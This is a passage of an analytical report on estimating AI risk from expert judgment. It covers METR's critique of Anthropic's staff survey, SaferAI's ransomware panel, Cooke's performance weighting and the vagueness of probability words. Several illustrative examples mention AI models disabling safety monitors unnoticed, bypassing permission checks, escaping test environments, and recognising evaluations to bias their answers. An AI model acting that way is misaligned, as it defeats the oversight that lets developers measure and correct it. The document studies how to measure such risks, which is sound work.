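The analyst also has to combine the experts' estimates. The simplest method is to average the lowest values, the best estimates and the highest values separately, but this can produce a range that none of the experts believes. If one expert says 1 to 5 companies and another says 200 to 300, the average range is about 100 to 150. Pooling the two experts' curves instead gives a curve with two peaks, which shows that the panel is split. Jiang and colleagues report that pooling may perform better, though the evidence is mixed and the method is harder to carry out. Both methods usually give every expert equal weight, but the analyst can choose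 different weights with either.

### The survey behind a "very low" rating

Anthropic used a much simpler survey to support its February 2026 rating for automated research. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

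Someone who thought the chance was 45% and someone who thought it was 0.01% would have chosen the same answer. Even a unanimous result would have shown only that everyone thought the chance was below 50%. The "very low" rating was for the risk of a catastrophe, which would require further steps, but Anthropic's argument relied on the model lacking the ability, not on those steps being unlikely.

Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic asked them why. It then reported that they had been "forecasting an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly given the lower answer, and that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. The accurate summary was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly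 answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error.

METR graded its other criticisms of the survey by how much they mattered:

| Criticism | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Staff are probably not well calibrated about how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and they may have felt pressure to change them | Minor |
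| The title and wording suggested that the purpose was to rule the capability out | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

METR pointed to the wording of a table that asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

METR was probably right to treat the scale as a bigger problem than the sample size. If 1,000 employees had all answered "below 50%", Anthropic would have known more about what its staff believed, but hardly more about whether the probability was 1% or 40%. The follow-up could also have biased the results even if nobody felt pressured, because Anthropic let people correct themselves if they might have set the bar too low, but not if they might have set it too high. Under the IDEA protocol, everyone would have discussed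 the threshold and answered again.

The survey also asked about the wrong quantity, or at least an incomplete one. METR objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while humans chose the direction. Even a perfectly calibrated panel could therefore have ruled out full replacement without ruling out this danger.

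METR proposed adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting staff enter any percentage. It also wanted neutral wording, more respondents and a description of how much access each person had to the model. Letting staff enter a percentage seems better than adding an option, because with the extra option somebody who believes 5% would still have to choose the same answer as somebody who believes 45%. Percentages would also show how much the dissenters affect the average. If eleven people had answered 2% and five had answered 60%, the average would have been about 20%, which is too high to call very low.

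METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's rating, both because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

### SaferAI's panel on cyberattacks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, used the IDEA protocol for a much more detailed exercise in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine types of attack. Each model estimates the expected damage per year from four factors:

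expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

They further split the probability of success into a probability for each step of an attack, such as getting into a network and moving through it. They contacted 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies.

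The experts had to connect these factors to what AI models can do. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each factor, they chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from one of the benchmarks. For each task, they asked the experts what the factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could do that task and all the easier ones. When a new model comes out, an analyst can find the hardest task it solves and look up the matching estimates without calling the panel together again.

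Neither benchmark measures skills such as tricking employees into revealing passwords, so the experts had to extrapolate for those steps. The estimates also stop at the hardest task, so they can't distinguish between two models that both solve everything. The process was also laborious because, with ten factors and five tasks for each, every expert had to provide 50 best estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them after an online discussion.

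Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. An expert who knows that eight competent colleagues disagree has some reason to be less sure. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts allowed for disagreement and others hardly did. The correlation doesn't measure calibration, because a confident outlier may be the only person who is right.

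Some answers didn't make sense. One expert's estimate for a scenario with AI assistance was only a third of the baseline value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks, as if the AI's capability had no effect on the value being estimated. The expert may have believed this, but haste or fatigue is more likely. Organisers could program the answer form to flag both patterns and ask the expert to confirm the answers before the discussion.

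The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder.

### Language models as estimators

Nine models with this many factors need thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five cybersecurity experts. For the ransomware model, they could compare its estimates with the human panel's.

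The language model's probabilities differed from the human experts' by only 6% on average and 15% at most, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow when an analyst multiplies the factors. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each half as large, the total is one eighth as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

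The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, since all five were the same model with different instructions. They sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a harder task than for an easier one, which is incoherent because the instructions stated that the attackers' AI could do both.

In the model of espionage by the most capable states, current AI appeared to reduce the total risk. The language model had argued that AI tools could hinder such attackers, but Murray and colleagues also blame its ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. Suppose the baseline for some factor has a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100, which gives a mean of about 23 by the PERT formula. If the language model then estimates 5, 12 and 20 for attackers with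 AI, the minimum and most likely value rise, but the mean falls to about 12 because the maximum is so much lower.

Murray and colleagues suspect that the language model underestimates the total risk. This is plausible, but the human panel is not a reliable standard either, because experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

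### Asking for a distribution over severity levels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked more experts about more risks, in much less detail. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 types of AI risk, using the Delphi method, from which the IDEA protocol descends. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts gave estimates and reasons, read anonymous summaries of the others' responses, and could revise their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

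For each risk they knew about, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of severity: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The question covered the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that those groups would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

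| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

A distribution preserves information that a single grade loses. An expert who puts all 100 points on "substantial" gives a mean severity of 3, and so does one who puts 40 on "negligible", 20 on "substantial" and 40 on "catastrophic". These two experts would make very different decisions about safeguards. In the MIT results, dangerous capabilities and competition have the same mean severity, but the experts thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was noticeably more likely. The mean also treats each step on the scale as equal, although "substantial"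 covers 1 to 99 casualties and "catastrophic" starts at a million deaths.

For all this detail, the percentages themselves need caution. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the catastrophes are probably correlated. They didn't ask the experts for the combined probability, though it would have been a useful check. An expert who thinks the combined probability is 30% may realise that some of the separate estimates are too high, or that they mostly describe the same few events.

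The severity scale is another source of doubt. It puts a $100 billion loss on the same level as a million deaths, and experts may have pictured different outcomes when they used the word "catastrophic". During pilot testing, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some existing harms exceeded the lower figure. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a category.

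The choice of experts may also have pushed the estimates up. Some participants nominated themselves, everyone rated only the risks in their own field, and people who choose to study a danger may worry about it more than others do. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty in the panel's average and does not account for this possible bias. Individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was.

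### Detailed models and overall estimates

The MIT panel estimated each risk as a whole, while SaferAI estimated the parts of each risk separately and combined them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that separate estimates make it easier to find the source of a disagreement and to test a prediction. Two experts whose overall estimates differ tenfold may find that they disagree only about how many criminals would attempt an attack, and they can then look for data on that number. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but damage hardly changes, its builders can look for the factor they got wrong.

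Multiplying estimates together can also multiply their errors. If four factors are each estimated at twice their true value, the product is 16 times too high. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but nobody can count on that when the same people estimate every factor.

As with the claims in a safety case, multiplying the probabilities of linked steps as if they were independent gives too low an overall probability. Suppose an attack has five steps and an average attacker has a 50% chance at each. Treating the steps as independent gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But an attacker who gets through the first step is probably more skilled than average. If the chance at each later step is then 80%, the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%. SaferAI dealt with this by asking for the probability of each step given success in the one before.

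A more basic weakness is that a detailed model covers only the routes to harm that somebody thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts. It points out that developers of general-purpose AI can't specify in advance how a system might fail, whereas the nuclear and aerospace industries, where these methods come from, usually can. An expert who gives an overall estimate can add something for unknown routes, but readers can't tell whether the expert did so or how much they added.

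One intermediate approach that Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe uses only three probabilities: that the AI has the capability, that somebody misuses that capability if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. Multiplying invented values of 50%, 10% and 1% gives a 0.05% probability of harm. Assessors choose broad likelihood bands instead of exact figures, which suits the quality of the evidence but brings back some of the problems of risk matrices.

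Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the best way to model AI risks. A developer can reduce its dependence on any one method by asking the panel for an overall estimate before anyone sees the detailed model, then comparing it with the model's result. If the panel's overall estimate is 1% and the model gives 0.02%, either the model leaves out something important or the experts' intuition is too pessimistic, and the panel should discuss which before anyone publishes a rating. The detailed model deserves more weight for ransomware, where past attacks provide data on several factors, than for sabotage by an AI model, where almost every factor would be a guess.

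## Weighting experts by their past accuracy

If some members of a panel are better judges than others, the organisers can give the better judges' answers more weight. They first ask everyone *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts don't. *Performance weighting* then weights each expert's answers in proportion to their accuracy on these questions. Panels have used it for nuclear safety, food poisoning and volcanic eruptions, so the evidence for it comes from those fields and not from AI ratings.

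### How Cooke's classical model scores an expert

The best-known version is the "classical model", developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Each expert answers a set of seed questions, often ten, as well as the panel's main questions. Each answer consists of three values, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. For example, an expert asked how many of 500 test runs ended with a model bypassing a permission check might answer 5, 20 and 60.

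These three values create four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the truth falls below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, compares these expected shares (p) with the actual shares (s) over N seed questions:

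statistic = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

The sum over the four bins is called the relative entropy, and it is zero if the actual shares match the expected ones exactly. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. Cooke reads this probability from a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

Suppose expert X answers ten seed questions, and the true values fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 times in the four bins:

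20 × (0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45)) ≈ 1.50

A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 68% of the time, so X scores 0.68. For expert Y, the true values fall in the four bins 4, 1, 1 and 4 times, which gives a statistic of 27.25 and a score of about 0.000005.

The score drops very quickly as more true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges:

| True values in the four bins | Inside the 90% range | Calibration score |
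|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 (the best possible with ten seeds) |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 2 of 10 | 0.000005 |

Low scores are common. Of the 530 experts in Cooke's data from 2006 to 2019, only 140 scored above 0.05, although most panels had at least one such expert. Nane and Cooke (2024) acknowledge in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* that the chi-square distribution is a poor approximation with so few seeds. They consider it good enough to detect large differences between experts, but a gap between 0.5 and 0.7 is not strong evidence that one expert is more accurate.

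An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges. Cooke therefore adds an *information score*, which is higher when an expert's probability is more concentrated. The analyst takes the smallest range that covers every expert's values (and the true value, if known), extends it by, for example, 10% at each end, and spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin. Then:

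information = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here q is the fraction of the whole range a bin takes up. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. The true value otherwise plays no part, so an expert can score as very informative while being completely wrong.

An expert's weight is the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The calibration score mostly determines the weight because it usually differs by a factor of 10,000 or more between the best and worst members of a panel, while the information score differs much less.

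With the cut-off, experts can maximise their expected weight over a large number of questions only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine where to put the cut-off. Analysts usually try different values and keep the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. According to Cooke's *Response to discussants* (2008), some practitioners instead set it low enough for every expert to keep some weight.

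Cooke does not use the Brier score for weighting, and Nane and Cooke explain why with two imaginary weather forecasters. Both give the same ten probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%, and use each one on 100 days. One forecaster is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it rains on 1% of the days with a forecast below 50% and on 99% of the days with a forecast above 50%. The badly calibrated forecaster gets the better Brier score, about 0.09 against 0.17. Nane and Cooke see this as a flaw in the score, but anybody deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer that forecaster, whose forecasts are almost always on the right side of 50%. Putting calibration first is a choice, and it makes more sense when readers will take the published figures at face value.

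### How weighting changes a published range

Suppose experts X and Y each estimate the number of companies, out of 1,000, where a model will disable a safety monitor and staff will not notice for more than a week. The analyst uses a range of 0 to 110 companies and averages the two experts' distributions, first with equal weights and then with performance weights.

| | Low (5%) | Middle (50%) | High (95%) | Mean |
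|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert X | 5 | 30 | 100 | 43 |
| Expert Y | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Panel, equal weights | 1 | 5 | 93 | 24 |
| Panel, performance weights | 5 | 30 | 100 | 43 |

Y's information score on this question is 3.14, compared with 0.13 for X, because Y's range is narrow. But X's weight is 0.68 × 0.13, or about 0.09, while Y's is only 0.000005 × 3.14, or about 0.00002. Y would have 0.02% of the total weight without a cut-off, and the cut-off reduces that to zero.

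The top of the published range hardly changes, but the middle estimate rises from 5 companies to 30, and the mean nearly doubles. If the overconfident expert had been the pessimist, weighting would have lowered the estimate instead.

Y could still be right about this question. The seed questions showed that Y's ranges are too narrow, not that Y's middle values are too low. Nane and Cooke found that accurate middle values and good calibration are only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.25. In a typical panel, the expert with the most accurate middle values had a calibration score of just 0.02. An analyst could keep Y's middle value and widen the range around it, but the classical model only weights experts' answers and never adjusts them.

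### Tests on questions that did not set the weights

Performance weighting almost always scores well on the seed questions that produced the weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that it beat equal weighting on those questions in 32 of 33 studies. A stronger test uses other questions, but the quantities that a panel was set up to estimate are rarely observed later. Colson and Cooke therefore calculated the weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the result on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, including the original 33, and performance weighting did better in 42.

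Performance weighting won in the sense that its combined panel had a higher product of calibration and information. On calibration alone, equal weighting did slightly better, with an average score of 0.54 compared with 0.43, where perfectly calibrated assessors would average 0.5. Performance weighting scored higher overall because its ranges were narrower. That helps someone who has to plan around the estimate, but the benefit is less clear for a safety rating, where a range that ends too low may do more damage than one that is too wide.

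Clemen (2008) reported an earlier, less favourable test in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*. Clemen asked whether the method rewards honesty on each question, and how well it performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. According to Cooke's reply, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

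Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting, because it shifts weight towards the experts who did badly on the missing question. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%. Over all ten tosses they did equally well, so they get equal weight, and the panel's probability of tails is 50%. If you remove one of the tails, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the other's weight, and the panel's probability of tails falls to 32%. Removing a head likewise lowers the panel's probability of heads to 32%.

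The objection to Clemen's test is sound. Cooke also split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other.

| Test | Cases | Performance weighting better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one seed removed at a time | 14 studies | 9 (64%) |
| Cooke, each half predicts the other | 26 runs | 20 (77%) |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% predicts 20% | 33 studies | 26 (79%) |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% predicts 20% | 49 studies | 42 (86%) |

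The later tests also have weaknesses. A study with ten seeds has only two left for scoring, and Cooke, who invented the method, took part in all three favourable tests. Other researchers have had mixed results. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but not across an expanded set of 40, though some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ from those of the standard software.

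A separate group, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, combined Cooke's weights with the IDEA protocol in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. They used 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, which 58 experts in eight groups had answered before anyone knew the results. The median calibration score was 0.36 with equal weights and no higher with performance weights. The information score rose from 1.14 to about 1.6 with the better versions of the method. The gain was again in narrower ranges, and it was measured on the same questions that set the weights. Hemming and colleagues conclude that improvement cannot be guaranteed in advance.

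Performance weighting has also clearly failed in some cases, despite its good average. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, it looked better than equal weighting on the original seed questions but scored less than half as well on the held-out ones. Colson and Cooke found that the quality of the best expert mattered most. When the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, the performance-weighted panel's combined score was typically 1.54 times that of the equally weighted panel, compared with 1.14 times otherwise.

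The weights can be very unstable. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight under at least one of these choices, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues say that such tests validate the method but not a particular set of weights. A developer that publishes a performance-weighted estimate should therefore show how much the estimate changes when one or two seed questions are left out.

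### Whether the differences between experts are real

Equal weighting would be the natural choice if experts' accuracy differed only by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck explained the differences in 49 studies by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. By luck alone, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three studies, but this happened in 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

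This is good evidence that some people did consistently better than others on the same set of questions. It doesn't show that they would do better on the next panel, because someone who was tired throughout the session would also have done consistently badly.

Research on forecasting tournaments supports a simpler use of past accuracy, which is to select the people who have been most accurate. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) reports that the benefits of choosing small groups of proven forecasters hold across different systems for collecting predictions. Colson and Cooke point out that relying on the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters gives zero weight to 98% of its participants. However, these forecasters made many predictions, mostly about current events.

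Recent studies have compared ways of scoring experts. Nane and Cooke weighted experts by a different measure of calibration, which doesn't penalise an expert whose estimates are nearly all too high or nearly all too low. The typical panel's calibration score was 0.34 with these weights, 0.29 with equal weights and 0.64 with the best version of the classical model, although the classical model had an advantage because it was tuned on the same questions. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five scoring rules on 6,864 estimates from 49 studies and found that they behave differently. An expert's influence can therefore depend on the analyst's choice of rule, which is a good reason to choose it before seeing the answers.

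### Other ways to combine estimates

Analysts who don't have seed questions still have to choose a formula. For X and Y, averaging the low, middle and high values separately would give a joint range of 3 to 52 companies, with a middle value of 16. The top of this range is about half the highest number X considers possible.

The evidence against this shortcut is fairly strong. Colson and Cooke report that ranges made this way had calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies. Hemming and colleagues found a typical score of 0.10, compared with 0.36 when they averaged the full distributions with equal weights.

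Averaging experts' distributions also gives better single estimates than averaging their middle values. In one study, 48 experts guessed how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle values was 533, but the middle value of their combined distribution was close to the correct answer, 200. Across 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging middle values typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as those from an equally weighted combined distribution, and 1.65 times as large as those from a performance-weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them into one distribution, which requires no seed questions.

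The choice of formula can matter even more for the probability of a single event. Suppose five experts put the annual probability of a serious sabotage incident at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%.

| Method | Panel's probability |
|---|---|
| Mean | 7.3% |
| Averaged log-odds | 1.6% |
| Median | 1% |
| Averaged log-odds, then extremized | 0.012% |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). When log-odds are averaged, a change from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as one from 1% to 9%. *Extremizing* multiplies the averaged log-odds by a number greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. Mandel and Barnes used the same formula to correct the Canadian analysts' underconfidence, and the table uses their multiplier of 2.2.

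One eccentric expert cannot easily distort the median, but the median also ignores a well-informed minority. If the most worried expert went from 30% to 90%, the median would stay at 1%, while the mean would rise to 19%. Averaged log-odds are very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the least worried expert changed 0.1% to 0.0001%, the result would fall from 1.6% to 0.4%, while the mean would hardly change. Nobody can check whether an expert's 0.0001% should have been 0.1%, so averaging log-odds gives great influence to the estimates with the least support.

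Extremizing makes sense when experts have separate evidence. If five people start from even odds, and each finds independent evidence that justifies 70%, the combined evidence justifies about 99%. But if they all read the same file, as members of an AI panel often do, their evidence largely overlaps, and 70% may already be right.

Extremizing can even push estimates for rare events in the wrong direction. Suppose the usual rate of some incident is 0.1%, and several experts with separate evidence all estimate 1%. Their combined evidence supports a probability above 1%, but the formula moves the estimate further from 50%, to 0.004%.

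The mean of the experts' estimates is the safest default for a catastrophic risk. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability for calculating expected harm. One badly wrong expert can still make it far too high, so a developer should publish the individual estimates next to it.

### Seed questions for dangerous AI behaviour

According to Hemming and colleagues, a good seed question should require the same knowledge as the real questions and have the same format. It should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that experts can't form a judgement. Predictions are better than questions about the past, and at least two people who know the subject should check that the questions are fair.

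AI developers have plenty of material that could meet these conditions:

| Possible seed question | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| In how many of 200 unpublished test runs will the new model break a stated rule? | The answer arrives within days | Employees may have seen early results, and the test may not resemble real use |
| Of the next 500 alerts from a monitor, how many will reviewers confirm as real misbehaviour? | It concerns real use | Only the developer can check the answer |
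| How many break-outs from test environments will developers disclose in the next six months? | It is close to the behaviour that matters | Developers may not notice or disclose every incident |
| How many of 50 novices with AI help will complete a laboratory task? | It measures help given to people, not just test scores | The trial is slow and expensive |

Unpublished evaluation results are probably the most practical source of questions for testing experts' accuracy, since developers produce them constantly. But Jackson and colleagues warn that these results don't translate directly into real-world risk. An expert could also become very good at predicting them without knowing much about attackers or how companies supervise AI systems.

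Incident counts are closer to the real risk, but participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried about bias in what gets reported. Records often lack detail about what the AI did, and common databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI was involved. An expert who predicts such counts well may simply understand reporting habits. The forecasting question should therefore specify which database or disclosure will settle it.

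The most dangerous behaviours create a technical problem for Cooke's scoring, because the true count in a test is often zero. Suppose an expert correctly expects zero in every case and gives zero as both the low and the middle value. The usual rules place a true value that equals the low value in the lowest bin, which should contain only 5% of the true values. After ten such questions, all ten true values are in that bin, and the expert's calibration score is less than one in a trillion. Hemming and colleagues replaced zeros in their experts' answers with tiny positive numbers to keep the three values apart, but a true value of zero would still fall in the lowest bin.

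Seed questions in this format therefore need answers well above zero, so they have to ask about milder and more common misbehaviour. Organisers could also ask for probabilities of single events and use Brier scores, but these barely distinguish between experts when the events almost never happen. With either method, the questions that can measure skill are about more common behaviour than the questions that matter most.

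The seed questions should also differ from each other. The chi-square calculation treats them as independent, but ten questions about one new model are not. If the model is more capable than expected, an expert may estimate too low on all ten because of a single mistake, and lose all weight. An expert who generally overestimates AI progress could get a high score for the same reason. Organisers can reduce this problem by using several models and behaviours, and by including some questions where a more capable model would produce a lower number.

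The choice of questions can matter more than the choice of experts. In the ice sheet study, Nane and Cooke found that differences between questions explained about 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. A developer that already knew how its own staff had answered could easily choose seed questions that produced the weights it wanted. An outside organisation should choose the questions, or at least approve them before the panel meets.

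### Whether skill on seed questions carries over to catastrophes

Cooke and colleagues admit that the results of their tests might not apply to a panel's real questions if experts did better or worse for reasons specific to the seed questions. This is a bigger concern for AI catastrophes than for most of the subjects they studied. A volcanologist who predicts next month's gas readings uses much of the knowledge needed to predict an eruption. Predicting how often a model will break a rule in testing is only one part of predicting an AI catastrophe, which also involves attackers, safeguards, company behaviour and events that have never happened.

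The direct evidence on extreme risks is discouraging, because forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-term risk estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Accurate forecasters may still be better at judging catastrophes, but weighting by accuracy may not bring the estimates closer together, and nobody can yet check whether it makes them more accurate.

A sensible compromise is to use performance weights only for quantities similar to the seed questions. For a cyberattack, these might be how often a model completes a certain step or how often a monitor catches it. The panel could use equal weights for quantities such as how many attackers would try, or how likely an incident is to grow into a catastrophe. A developer could also publish the result with equal weights throughout. The choice of weights hardly matters if the two results are close, but if they differ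 tenfold, readers should know that the rating depends on trusting a few experts' scores on the seed questions.

A severity rating that weights experts by their past accuracy may depend on just one person. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best-performing weights gave the same result as using only the best expert's answers. Cooke argues that experts given zero weight have not been rejected, since a smaller group already captures what they contributed. Outsiders may not find this convincing if the one remaining expert works for the company that built the model.

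No AI risk panel is known to have used performance weights. Jackson and colleagues discuss human experts, skilled forecasters and language models as sources of estimates, but don't name any panel that weighted these sources by their accuracy on seed questions. Touzet and colleagues list "scalable, calibrated expert judgment" as a subject for future work. The obstacles are partly practical. Cooke and colleagues say that good seed questions take time and deep knowledge of the subject, and that finding analysts who can run the method and explain it to the people in charge is even harder.

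Language models that stand in for experts would be easier to test this way, because they can answer hundreds of seed questions cheaply. The questions would need unpublished answers, since a model may have seen published ones in training. Jackson and colleagues also warn that using AI systems to help estimate the risks of AI systems is circular, and that capable models may recognise an evaluation and bias their answers.

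Developers could start collecting seed answers from their own staff now, even if they don't yet use them to weight the experts. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, for example, could have included ten questions about evaluation results due the following week. Ten answers each would have been too few to rank the employees reliably, but enough to show whether most of their 90% ranges were far too narrow.

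## How readers misread probability words

The developer usually publishes a panel's probability as a word or short phrase, however carefully the panel estimated it. Readers then have to turn the phrase back into a probability, and their estimate is often far from the panel's.

In March 1951, Sherman Kent and his colleagues on the CIA's Board of National Estimates told US policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Kent what odds the Board had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

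Kent then asked the other members of the Board, who had all agreed to the wording, what probability they had meant by it. He recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Members of a committee that approves "very low but not negligible" could easily have different probabilities in mind too.

Kent's solution was to attach numbers to a few standard words. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5 points. Kent wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases like "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". Many colleagues ignored the idea, laughed at it or attacked it, and Kent gave up on printing the list in every estimate.

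In a survey at the CIA, described in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark found general agreement about what "probable" and a few equivalents mean, but much disagreement about other expressions.

Readers can interpret even a fairly clear probability word very differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which compares language models with people, draws on two older studies of the word "likely". In a 1967 study, the average reading was 72%. In a 1982 study, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. If a developer writes that a safeguard is "likely" to hold, a reader who takes this to mean 55% expects it to fail three times as often as a reader who takes it to mean 85%.

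### Three official scales

Several organisations have since adopted scales that tie each probability word to a numeric range. ICD 203, the US standard for intelligence analysis, includes one. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces NATO's, and Mastrandrea and colleagues set out the one the IPCC uses for climate research.

| Level | ICD 203 | NATO | IPCC |
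|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | "Almost no chance", 1–5% | "Highly unlikely", below 10% | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | No separate word | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 10–40% | 0–33% |
| Even | "Roughly even chance", 45–55% | "Even chance", 40–60% | "About as likely as not", 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 60–90% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | No separate word | 90–100% |
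| Highest | "Almost certain", 95–99% | "Highly likely", above 90% | "Virtually certain", 99–100% |

The scales used by US intelligence analysts, NATO analysts and climate scientists define common words differently. Their ranges for "unlikely" overlap only between 20% and 33%. An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the US scale and "unlikely" on the other two. An event with a 40% chance can be "unlikely" on the US and NATO scales but not on the climate scale.

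The IPCC's ranges also overlap. "Unlikely" goes down to zero, so it includes the ranges for "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". A reader who expects separate bands could easily take "unlikely" to mean 10–33%.

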